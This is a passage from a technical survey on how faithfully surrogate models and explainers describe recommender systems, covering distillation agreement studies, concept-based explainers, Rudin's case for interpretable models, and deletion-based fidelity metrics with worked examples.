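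Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar test with larger image classifiers. The teachers could already recognise five kinds of wading bird. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into one corner of the students' training images, with a different digit for each kind of bird. A student could then match the teacher by using either the bird or the digit. In the test images, the digits were random.

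The table gives the students' accuracy on the test images, where guessing would score 20%. The teachers scored between 97% and 100% throughout, so a student's accuracy is nearly the same as its agreement with the teacher.

| Teacher and student | Outputs only, no digits | Outputs only, digits on half the images | Outputs only, digits on all images | SubDistill, digits on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
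| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

When the researchers altered the images one patch at a time, the output-only student's predictions depended mainly on the corner with the digit. SubDistill, which also trains the student to match the teacher's internal layers, did much better on this test, but it needs access to those layers.

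Most purchase data probably doesn't contain a correlation as strong as a digit that always identifies the bird, but agreement still fell by 7 to 27 percentage points when only half the images had digits. The students also benefited from training settings that Chormai and colleagues chose using images with random digits. Someone with only a recommender's ordinary logs can't choose settings that way.

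Imitation does pass on some of the teacher's mechanism. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher on recoloured photographs so that it learned to ignore colour. They then trained a student only on ordinary photographs, using the teacher's probabilities for them. The student gave the same answer before and after a photograph was recoloured 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher and 92.5% for the teacher itself. The student's figure dropped considerably when its teacher had no colour training, so a large part of the improvement came from that training.

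Ojha and colleagues suggest that a model's probabilities show how close each image lies to the boundary between two answers, so a second model trained to match them also copies part of that boundary. If so, an explainer trained on a recommender's scores should learn more about it than one trained on yes-or-no answers. The effect was weaker when the original model was a transformer and the copy was a convolutional network, which has a quite different design. It may be weaker still for rule lists and linear formulas, which have even less in common with a neural recommender.

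Studies of language models also find that students inherit only part of the teacher's mechanism. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students share more of the teacher's most influential interactions between inputs than undistilled students do. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with its distilled version, DistilGPT2, on the task of continuing a series of numbers. The student kept several of the teacher's attention heads (components that move information between words), combined the work of two other components in one, and lost one head. Disabling the head that detects numbers reduced the student's preference for the right answer by 88%, compared with 33% for the teacher. An explainer that inherited a recommender's mechanism this imperfectly could identify a real reason for a recommendation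 but give a badly wrong estimate of its importance.

Haskins and Adams also found that a small difference in outputs does not reliably indicate similar computation. The language model BERT and its distilled version differed less in their outputs than the GPT-2 pair did, but scored lower on a measure of internal similarity. This comparison is limited because neither BERT model was good at the task, and the distilled one slightly preferred the wrong answer. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a teacher's outputs don't convey everything a student can learn from it. Students trained to match selected internal circuits of the teacher as well as its outputs outperformed students trained on outputs alone.

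### Concepts, shared architecture and leaked scores

Agreement can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, explain a fraud detector for an online shop through concepts, which are attributes that human fraud analysts already use. One part of their explainer estimates a probability $\hat{c}_i$ that each concept applies to a transaction. Another part assigns the concepts weights $\alpha_i$, and the explainer's score is

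$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat{c}_i .$$

Bento and colleagues measure fidelity as one minus the average absolute difference between the explainer's score and the detector's. Even a useless explainer can have high fidelity by this measure. If a detector's scores all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, an explainer that always outputs 0.2 has a fidelity of at least 90%.

ConceptDistil reached 97.10% when the detector was a neural network and 91.43% when it was a set of boosted decision trees. A plain distilled network without concepts reached 98.44% and 93.31%. Bento and colleagues believe the neural network was easier to copy because the explainers were also neural networks and so tended to learn similar patterns. A gap of more than five points can therefore come from a similarity between model types, even if the concepts describe both detectors equally well.

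The explainer's concept weights add up to one, but the network that sets them sees the whole transaction, so it can choose new weights each time. Suppose a recommender scores a film at 0.7, and the explainer's concepts are "action", with a probability of 0.9, and "comedy", with 0.1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce the score exactly. If the recommender had scored the film at 0.3, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would have done so. Some choice of weights can match any score between the lowest and highest concept probabilities, even if the recommender uses neither concept. The weights are then only the values that match the score, and a reader could easily mistake them for the influence of each concept.

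Several of the same researchers later built DiConStruct, which arranges the concepts in a causal graph. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) require the vocabulary of such an explainer to be complete. They measure completeness by how accurately a model given only the concepts can predict the black box's outputs. In the film example, genre has a completeness of 95%. Moreira and colleagues admit that completeness is a strong assumption that may fail in many tasks.

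Low completeness is a sign that the vocabulary lacks something. High completeness is less informative, because it is a kind of output agreement. If everyone who met condition C also met condition G, genre would be 100% complete even though the recommender ignores it.

The causal graph doesn't remove this difficulty. To find a concept's effect, DiConStruct switches the concept on or off in the explainer's graph and recalculates the score there, without running the black box on a changed input. In the film example, switching off "thriller" would change the explainer's prediction from yes to no, but the recommender would keep suggesting the film to anyone who still met condition C.

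DiConStruct has a global version, which uses the same weights for every case, and a local version, which sets new weights for each case and also receives the black box's score as an input. The table compares the two versions' fidelity, measured as before, for a bird-photograph classifier and a neural network that detects fraud.

| Explainer | Bird photographs | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, global | 94.3% | 96.6% |
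| Plain distilled network, no concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| DiConStruct, local | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The local version beats even the plain network, which isn't constrained by concepts. Moreira and colleagues attribute this to the score that the local version receives. In the extreme case, an explainer could copy the score to its output, reach 100%, and attach any reason. RecExplainer's intention alignment has a milder version of the same advantage because it receives the recommender's user vector.

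### How closely students match their teachers

Many students don't even match their teachers' outputs well. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found large differences even in cases where the student had the same design and size as its teacher, and so could have copied it perfectly. On a simple task, recognising handwritten digits with a small network, agreement on new images exceeded 99%. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the best of many ways of varying the training images reached 86% agreement for a student whose teacher combined five networks.

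A student model might fail to copy its teacher because the training data is too limited to tell a good copy from a bad one, or because the training procedure fails to find the good copy. More varied data helped only slightly, and the students often disagreed with the teacher even on the images used for distillation. In one experiment where the student and teacher had the same design, they agreed on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% teacher and 62.5% random values, so a near-perfect copy existed that ordinary training from random weights didn't find.

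Low agreement is hard to interpret. An explainer may match a recommender poorly because it can't express how the recommender works, or because training got stuck at a poor solution. Adding artificial histories to distinguish between hypotheses such as C and G can make training harder. Stanton and colleagues found that agreement on the training data fell as they added more varied examples.

High agreement has to be compared with a baseline, because two models that are right 95% and 75% of the time must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained further students on a different teacher, and found that these often matched the original teacher nearly as well as the students trained to copy it. To run the same check on a recommender, a researcher could train a second recommender on the same purchases, fit an explainer to it, and compare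 that explainer's outputs with those of the first recommender. If they matched almost as well as the outputs of the explainer fitted to the first recommender, most of the agreement would come from what any recommender learns from such data, such as which items are popular.

Later work supports this caution. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text. They compared ordinary students with models trained independently and with students whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability. The ordinary students were often only marginally more similar to the teacher than these controls were. Where they were clearly more similar, the extra similarity often came disproportionately from cases the teacher got wrong.

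Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers that an explainer has copied a recommender, because both models could have learned the correct answers from the same data. But a shared mistake doesn't show that both models made it for the same reason. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained their student models partly on the correct labels, so the students probably resembled their teacher less than an explainer trained only on a recommender's outputs would resemble the recommender.

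The pattern holds beyond a few difficult setups. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of training data and found that students never agreed with their teacher 100% of the time, even when they had the same design. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well a student performed and how closely it agreed with its teacher. None of these experiments involved recommenders. Some recommenders may be easier to copy, as the distilled SASRec's results on Steam suggest.

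### From the imitator's prediction to its text

In the film example, the recommender and its imitator give the same answers for different reasons. If the imitator is a language model, the text it writes about a prediction may also fail to describe how it made that prediction.

Suppose a language model has learned condition C perfectly and matches the recommender on every possible history. When asked for a reason, it may still write that the user enjoys thrillers, because people often explain film recommendations that way and its training data contains many such explanations. If another language model predicts from genre and reports this accurately, its explanation correctly describes that model but not the recommender. A faithful explanation normally requires the language model to predict the way the recommender does and to describe accurately how it predicts.

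When a surrogate is readable, as a linear formula is, the only gap is between the surrogate and the recommender. But simulating a complex model may require a decision tree so large that people can no longer understand it, as Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) observe in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*.

Lei and colleagues expect language models to remove this dilemma, but they make an assumption for each gap. They assume first that a model which matches the recommender's predictions also imitates its logic, and second that the model can then describe that logic. Their tests of retrieval, ranking and yes-or-no answers measure how well the outputs match, which is a precondition for the first assumption and has no bearing on the second.

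The experiments also don't test whether a language model imitates the recommender better than a simple, readable model would, or by how much. They include no linear formula, decision tree or rule list, and the distilled SASRec is itself a black box.

To test the explanations, Lei and colleagues trained another model to predict the recommender's score from the explanation text alone. This model made smaller errors with RecExplainer's explanations than with those of untuned language models. But RecExplainer's explanations typically begin by stating whether the user will like the item, which helps predict the score even if the reasons that follow are false.

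One published RecExplainer example shows how loosely the reasons can be tied to the prediction. The recommender suggests *Tales of Symphonia Chronicles*, a role-playing game for the PlayStation 3, to someone who has bought *Burnout Paradise*, *Diablo III*, *Far Cry 3* and a Wii controller. When RecExplainer is asked to focus on consoles, its explanation mentions the genre and then says that the user has a PlayStation 3. When it is asked to focus on genres, the explanation leaves out the console and compares the game's party system and combat to *Burnout Paradise*, a racing game.

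Lei and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength, and it may be one for a customer who only cares about consoles. The two explanations are compatible, since SASRec's vectors could reflect both console and genre. But the recommender, the user and the game were the same both times, so the wording of the request determined which reason the user would read. If an auditor asked whether the recommendation depended on the user's console, the model could write a fluent answer about consoles whether or not the console had mattered.

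A surrogate therefore needs to be simple unless researchers have another way to check its explanations. Studying the language model's internal computation would probably make the surrogate unnecessary, since researchers who could reliably interpret a model of that size could presumably interpret SASRec directly. A more practical option is to treat each explanation as a guess and test it on the recommender. If an explanation gives the thrillers in the user's history as the reason for a recommendation, researchers can delete them and run *f* again. The language model is then useful because it suggests what to test, even if it reached its own prediction differently from the recommender.

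### The case for replacing the black box

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that for decisions that can seriously harm people, developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of training second models to explain black boxes. An interpretable model's own explanation is faithful because it describes the calculation that produced the prediction. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original.

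Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race can match a score that uses only the other two, just as the genre rule matches a recommender that uses only co-watched films. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well ignore race but does not claim to have shown this. Likewise, even if a surrogate without race closely matched COMPAS, that wouldn't show that COMPAS ignores race.

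Rudin's stronger objection is that a model whose outputs nearly match the black box's "might use completely different features", which applies even at 100% agreement. Rudin also argues that if an explainer agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust them. But anyone who can run both models can withhold the explanation wherever they disagree. In the film example, that would catch the 50 users on whom the models differ. It would miss the 475 who get the recommendation and read a false reason for it, because there the outputs match.

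The proposal to replace black boxes depends on whether interpretable models are accurate enough. Rudin calls it a myth that they are necessarily less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Making the models easier to interpret helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions.

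Moreira and colleagues chose a separate explainer so that the original model would keep its accuracy. They compared their fraud detector with a concept bottleneck model, which has to make its prediction from human concepts. With false alarms limited to 5% of legitimate transactions, the black box caught 63% of fraud and the bottleneck model caught 47%. On bird photographs, the black box detected 79% of target birds in the test data and the bottleneck model detected 67%, although the bottleneck model had done slightly better on the validation data. These losses are substantial, but they come from one type of interpretable model, trained to give equal weight to predicting concepts and outcomes. A different design or weighting might lose less.

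Recommenders are a hard case for Rudin's argument because its claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, and a list of item IDs has none. Still, the path model of Zhang and colleagues, trained on clicks alone, was slightly more accurate on Pinterest than their embedding-based recommender trained alone. This is only one comparison on one dataset, but it shows that a readable recommender need not be less accurate.

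A recommender for a million products can't be small enough to read in full, but it may not need to be. Rudin notes that a large logical model can still give a short explanation for each case. Recommenders that add up a fixed contribution from each past purchase can do something similar. The full table of contributions would be enormous, but the few largest for a given recommendation would fit on a screen, and they would be actual terms of the calculation.

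The argument is also weaker against explanations that don't try to copy the whole recommender. "The service would not have suggested this film without these two in your history" can be true while leaving out almost everything else about *f*. Rudin accepts that such counterfactual statements exist but considers them insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because they don't help people combine the model's output with information it lacks. This limitation matters much less to someone choosing a film than to a judge deciding on bail.

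Rudin suggests that no organisation should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A shop could do this fairly cheaply by publishing the accuracy of a simple additive recommender alongside that of its own recommender. Customers and regulators would then know how much accuracy the shop gains by using a model that needs a separate explainer.

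Rudin proposes calling the output of surrogates that remain in use "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Some of that output would be accurate under the new name. In the film example, 95% of the people who get the recommendation have watched other thrillers, but that is not why they get it.

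## Tests that delete items from a user's history

If an explanation names past purchases, anyone who can run the recommender *f* can check the explanation by deleting those purchases and running *f* again. Researchers compare explainers using removal tests, which turn the results into scores.

### Five scores on one history

The mask from an explainer such as LXR puts the history in order of importance. Let *x* be the history, *y* the recommended item, $x_{-n}$ the history without its *n* most important interactions, and $x_{+n}$ a history that contains only those *n*. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, define four scores in essentially this form:

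$$\text{POS@}K = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{rank}(y; x_{-n}) \le K\bigr], \qquad \text{DEL} = \frac{f(x_{-n}, y)}{f(x, y)},$$

$$\text{INS} = \frac{f(x_{+n}, y)}{f(x, y)}, \qquad \text{CDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2\bigl(1 + \operatorname{rank}(y; x_{-n})\bigr)}.$$

POS is 1 if the item stays in the top *K* after the deletion and 0 if it drops out, so lower is better. DEL is the fraction of the item's score that remains, so lower is better. INS is the fraction that the named interactions produce by themselves, so higher is better. CDCG is 1 if the item stays in first place and shrinks as the item falls down the list. NEG is calculated like POS, but after deleting the least important interactions, which should leave the item where it is, so higher is better.

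In the older, averaged form, the test deletes the history in *T* equal steps, usually ten, until nothing is left. With $x^{(t)}$ for the history after step *t*,

$$\text{POS@}K = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{rank}(y; x^{(t)}) \le K\bigr].$$

Averaged CDCG works the same way. Averaged DEL and INS are means of the item's score as the test removes interactions or adds them back. These scores are not divided by *f*(*x*, *y*).

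In the example of the customer with five purchases, the stove's score is σ(*s* − 2), where *s* is the sum of 3 for the phone charger, 0.5 for the tent, 0.3 for the sleeping bag, 0.2 for the kettle and 0 for the novel. The shop's four other candidates score 0.80, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, whatever the customer has bought, so the stove ranks first with 0.88. One explainer ranks the purchases correctly, in the order charger, tent, sleeping bag, kettle, novel. Another puts the camping gear first, in the order tent, sleeping bag, kettle, charger, novel.

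| Purchases deleted | Stove, charger-first order | Stove, tent-first order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27, fourth | 0.82, first |
| 2 | 0.18, fourth | 0.77, second |
| 3 | 0.14, fourth | 0.73, second |
| 4 | 0.12, fourth | 0.12, fourth |
| 5 | 0.12, fourth | 0.12, fourth |

With *K* = 3, averaged POS is 0 for the first explainer and 3/5 for the second. The other scores are calculated the same way. The last two columns use a fixed length of two purchases.

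| Score | Better | Charger first, averaged | Tent first, averaged | Charger first, two purchases | Tent first, two purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS@3 | Lower | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| NEG@3 | Higher | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| DEL | Lower | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| INS | Higher | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| CDCG | Lower | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

All five scores favour the correct order. Even that order can't reach an averaged NEG of 1 here, because the last step deletes everything.

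### Faults in the averaged scores

Recommender researchers borrowed the averaged scores from computer vision, where researchers black out an image piece by piece. In *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025) found three faults in these scores.

One is that they mix interactions that support the recommendation with interactions that count against it. Suppose the customer also subscribes to a hotel magazine, which lowers the stove's score. Two explainers might rank the supporting purchases identically, but one might put the novel last and the other the magazine. Their averages would differ, although neither item would appear in an explanation of why the shop recommended the stove.

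Deletion tests also average scores over the whole history, while users see only a few reasons. An explainer that picks the best two films but ranks the rest badly can score lower than one that picks a mediocre pair and ranks the other ninety well.

The last fault is that each step deletes a percentage of the history. In the version of MovieLens 1M that Nguyen and colleagues used, users average 95 films, so the first step typically deletes nine or ten. For someone with 20 films, it deletes two. In their Amazon fashion data, users average between five and six purchases, so four or five of the ten steps can't delete anything new. Averaging over users with histories of different lengths therefore combines tests of quite different difficulty.

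To fix this, Baklanov and colleagues delete a fixed number of the most important supporting interactions and leave the contradictory ones out of the test. This makes the scores comparable between users and a much closer test of the explanation a user would see on a screen. However, the fixed-length scores that Barkan and colleagues adopted don't include NEG, which is a loss because the gap between POS and NEG shows whether an explainer's ordering of a history contains any information. If the order is random, deleting from the top and deleting from the bottom have the same effect on average, so POS and NEG should be about equal.

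On the Amazon data, with a matrix-factorisation recommender and *K* = 5, Nguyen and colleagues report a POS of 0.168 and a NEG of 0.172 for LIME-RS, and 0.170 and 0.169 for ACCENT. By this measure, both methods' orderings were about as good as random ones. On MovieLens 1M, the gap between POS and NEG was wide for every method.

### SPINRec and the path from one history to another

Barkan and colleagues' paper introduces an explainer called SPINRec and tests it with both forms of the scores. It uses path integration, a technique from image and language models. The method starts from a baseline history *z*, moves in a straight line to the user's real history *x*, and adds up the recommender's gradients on the way. The contribution of interaction *j* is

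$$m_j = (x_j - z_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial r_j}\bigl(r(t), y\bigr)\,dt, \qquad r(t) = z + t\,(x - z).$$

The contributions add up exactly to *f*(*x*, *y*) − *f*(*z*, *y*). For the stove, with an empty history as the baseline, the total is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The charger contributes 0.57, the tent 0.10, the sleeping bag 0.06, the kettle 0.04 and the novel nothing. A single gradient at the full history would understate these contributions because the logistic function is flattening there.

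With an empty baseline, any item the user hasn't bought has $x_j = z_j = 0$, so its contribution is zero. But a recommender's output also depends on which items are missing from a history. SPINRec therefore samples several real users' histories as baselines, computes the contributions from each, and keeps the set of contributions that does best on a removal score. Trying more than about ten baselines brought little gain.

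The table gives averaged POS@5 on MovieLens 1M for each user's top recommendation. MF is matrix factorisation, the VAE is a variational autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs a user's history, and NCF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. FIA estimates the influence of each past interaction, and ACCENT extends FIA. The similarity method ranks past films by their similarity to the recommended one.

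| Explainer | MF | VAE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 |
| Similarity | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| Plain path integration | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |

The version of LIME-RS tested here varies the user's history rather than keeping the user fixed and swapping the film. It still did no better than ranking by similarity when the recommender was MF, and it did worse with the other two recommenders. ACCENT did worse than similarity with all three. Evidently, a method that measures how the recommender responds can be less accurate than a crude guess based on similarity.

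SPINRec ranked first throughout, but with MF its lead over plain path integration is only 0.008, and the two have the same averaged DEL and INS. The sampled baselines helped more with the VAE and NCF. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to the greater role of missing interactions in those models. Removal tests can't check that explanation directly because they never add films the user hasn't seen.

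### Short explanations rarely change the recommendation

The fixed-length results are much less encouraging. The table shows how often the item stayed in the top five after SPINRec's highest-ranked interactions were deleted.

| Interactions deleted | MovieLens, MF | MovieLens, VAE | MovieLens, NCF | Yahoo, MF | Yahoo, VAE | Yahoo, NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5% | 90.3% | 86.4% | 72.2% | 74.0% | 68.6% |
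| 3 | 94.0% | 79.1% | 74.7% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 68.7% | 63.7% | 45.8% | 49.8% | 45.5% |

With MF on MovieLens, deleting two films removed the recommended film from the top five for only one user in forty, and no other method did better. The recommended film's score fell by an average of 2.6%. It can have lost first place for at most 38% of users, since the CDCG was 0.859 and falling to second place already lowers CDCG to 0.63.

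Suppose a service tells these users "we recommend this film because you watched these two". If "because" means that the film wouldn't otherwise have been in their top five, the explanation is false for 97.5% of them, though the two films may still have contributed more than any others. When ninety films each add a little to a score, no pair is necessary for the result, so a faithful short explanation would have to include the fact that the film would probably have been recommended anyway. Deleting two tracks has a larger effect for Yahoo users, possibly because their histories are shorter, at about 27 tracks each in Nguyen and colleagues' version of the data.

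SPINRec may also have missed better pairs. A user with 95 films has 4,465 possible pairs, and a matrix-factorisation model can score that many altered histories quickly. Testing every pair for a sample of users would show how often at least one could displace the film, and so how much of the 97.5% is due to SPINRec choosing the wrong pair. For sets of four films the count exceeds three million, so an exhaustive check soon becomes impractical.

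### The 2026 reproduction

Nguyen and colleagues re-implemented eleven methods and ran them on three datasets and six recommenders. They scored some of the methods in a different way, letting each method choose how many interactions to name. The score is the share of cases in which deleting the whole set pushes the item out of the top *K*. These are the results for MF and the top three:

| Explainer | MovieLens: dislodged | MovieLens: deletions | Yahoo: dislodged | Yahoo: deletions | Amazon: dislodged | Amazon: deletions |
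|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXR | 81.1% | 11.2 | 70.9% | 2.5 | 74.2% | 1.8 |
| ACCENT | 18.1% | 1.0 | 26.7% | 0.9 | 26.0% | 0.5 |
| PRINCE | 14.0% | 10.3 | 17.5% | 4.0 | 20.7% | 0.4 |

For the top five on MovieLens, LXR's success rate is 76% and ACCENT's is 15%, with nearly the same number of deletions. PRINCE, which searches a graph with random walks, deletes almost as many films as LXR on MovieLens but rarely succeeds.

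LXR and ACCENT are harder to compare because they select different numbers of items. LXR selects every item with a mask value above 0.5, while ACCENT adds interactions one by one, tracking the gap between scores, which keeps its sets small. LXR's 81% comes from deleting about an eighth of the average history. In Barkan and colleagues' results for the same dataset and type of recommender, LXR loses most of its advantage when both methods delete the same number of items. Deleting two films pushed the top recommendation out of the top five for 1.2% of users with LXR and 0.6% with ACCENT. With four films, the figures were 6.7% and 2.3%.

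ACCENT's low rate on Amazon has another cause. It appears to have named one purchase in 54% of cases and none in the rest, which fits its average of 0.54 deletions and the reported spread. When it did name a purchase, deleting it worked about half the time. Reporting only the overall 26% hides the difference between giving no answer and giving a wrong one, and a developer or an auditor would much prefer no answer.

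A high success rate means very little if a method can delete any number of interactions. On MovieLens with LightGCN, the graph method C2Explainer removed the recommended item from the top three in 89% of cases by deleting an average of 9,785 interactions, most of them other users'. When it could also add interactions, it reached 98% with more than 222,000 changes. Nobody could read an explanation that long, and nearly any recommendation would change if a service lost that much of its data.

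The two benchmarks don't agree well. For MF on MovieLens 1M, Nguyen and colleagues report an averaged POS@5 of 0.153 for LXR, 0.166 for LIME-RS and 0.209 for ACCENT. The corresponding figures in Barkan and colleagues' table are 0.457, 0.644 and 0.707. Part of the difference arises because Barkan and colleagues explain only each user's first recommendation, while Nguyen and colleagues average over the top five and find that lower-ranked items are easier to dislodge. That could lower every figure, but it doesn't obviously explain why LIME-RS is almost level with LXR in Nguyen and colleagues' results and far behind it in Barkan and colleagues'. The two teams also trained their own recommenders and tuned the explainers separately, so scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

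The ranking of the explainers can also change with the recommender. On the Amazon data, LXR did well with MF and the VAE, but LIME-RS beat it by a wide margin with DiffRec, which recommends by removing noise from a user's history. On MovieLens with MF, the ranking depended on the metric, with LXR best on POS and LIME-RS best on NEG. LXR's training penalises large masks, so it probably pushes many values close to zero, which may leave their order nearly arbitrary.

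### Histories unlike any in the training data

Removal tests share a problem with LXR's training, which is that a shortened history may be unlike anything the recommender was trained on. The VAE results on MovieLens show that this matters in practice. Given only SPINRec's top two films, the VAE scored the recommended film 3.6 times as high as it did with the full history, and 4.5 times as high with the top four. INS is supposed to measure the share of the score that a few films can restore, which should not exceed 100%.

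The recommender may be working normally. Its scores in the averaged tests are only around 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect if it divides a fixed total among thousands of films. A history of 95 varied films would spread that total thinly, while a history of two science fiction films would concentrate it on more science fiction. If so, explanations can get a higher INS by being narrow. With two films, ranking by similarity gets an INS of 2.8, well above FIA's 2.0, but deleting FIA's two films lowers the recommender's score by 19%, compared with only 10.5% for the similarity method's two. The deletion result is more credible because it is based on a nearly complete history.

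INS needs a baseline even when its values look reasonable. With MF, SPINRec's two films restore 80% of the score, but SHAP's two films restore 65%, even though SHAP is the weakest method on that test. A popular film may score well for someone with almost no history, so it would be wrong to credit SPINRec's two films with the full 80%.

The objection is weakest when the test deletes only a few items, since a user with 93 of 95 films left still has an ordinary history. This is a good reason to prefer fixed-length POS and DEL to the averaged scores and to INS.

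*Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) estimates how probable an altered input is and searches for a plausible one that changes the recommendation. The result depends on the model that estimates the probabilities, which can also be wrong.

Another reply is to retrain the model after deleting features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this method, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed. ROAR deletes the most important features from every example, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Because the new model is trained on shortened inputs, the shortened inputs it is tested on resemble its training data. A related test keeps the most important features and deletes the rest. Both tests require a full training run for each explanation method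 at each level of deletion.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model, though, not of *f*. If *f* used one of two phone chargers and ignored the other, a model retrained without the first can learn from the second and stay just as accurate, so a correct explanation will be marked wrong. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar problem with features that count against a prediction. ROAR leaves them in the data, where the new model can use them as clues. In the shop, the hotel magazine would remain after the deletions, and a retrained recommender could learn a good deal from it about who wants a stove. Cai and colleagues think this helps explain ROAR's surprising finding that many popular explanation methods do no better than random deletion.

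One proposal is to keep the top-ranked features and retrain only the model's last layer, so that the test still uses most of the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR's results depend partly on the structure of the data, whatever the model or explainer, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone. These studies are mostly of classifiers, so their findings may apply only partly to purchase histories. Still, retraining isn't a neutral standard for checking tests that take less computation.

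### Explainers that optimise the test

The two main terms of LXR's training loss are close to what INS and DEL measure. Barkan and colleagues introduced that loss and the averaged scores in the same 2024 paper. SPINRec goes further by computing a removal score for each candidate explanation of the case it is explaining and returning the one that scores best. Nguyen and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the same scores they reported.

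An explainer can arguably be trained on the deletion test and still be judged by it, because the deletions run on the real recommender. If removing the purchases it picks changes the recommendation, the recommendation did depend on them. A successful deletion proves the narrow claim "without these purchases you wouldn't have seen this item", however the purchases were found.

The reply is less convincing for the ranking of methods, because SPINRec gets about ten attempts per case while most of its rivals get one. LIME-RS gives different explanations on different runs, so choosing the best of ten runs would presumably improve its score too. Barkan and colleagues' comparison with plain path integration changes both the baselines and the selection. Averaging the contributions from the ten baselines, an option they mention, would show the effect of the baselines without selection.

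Optimisation can also find histories on which the recommender behaves oddly, and those count as successes. Cai and colleagues cite earlier researchers who searched directly for the deletions that change a prediction most and ended up with sequences that no longer reflected the model's normal behaviour. Choosing explanations with one score, such as INS, and reporting another, such as fixed-length POS, partly guards against this.

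### Deleting now or never having watched

"You got this recommendation because you watched *Alien*" has two readings. One is that today's recommender would drop the film if *Alien* weren't in the history. The other is that the service would not have recommended the film had the user never watched *Alien*, in which case the recommender would also have been trained on slightly different data. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, adopt the second reading. They delete the named items *E* from the user's history, retrain the recommender on the remaining data to get new parameters $\theta'$, and compute

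$$\text{CF} = \max_{j \neq i} f(u, j; \theta') - f(u, i; \theta').$$

This is the highest score among the other items minus the score of the recommended item *i*. A positive value means that *i* no longer ranks first. If retraining left the scores in the stove example unchanged, deleting the charger would give 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53, and deleting the tent would give 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.02. In this version, the deleted items become candidates again, as they would be for a user who had never bought them.

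Plain matrix factorisation doesn't take the history as an input, so deleting items can only mean retraining without them. Removing three films from one user's history hardly affects anybody else's vectors, so Yao and colleagues also tried a faster approximation that keeps the item vectors fixed and refits only the user's. This closely resembles deletion at inference in a recommender that computes the user vector from the history. Retraining and deletion at inference give more different results for obscure items, where a single viewer may have shaped the item's vector. Two training runs on identical data can give different recommendations, so a careful test would also retrain without deleting anything and subtract that variation.

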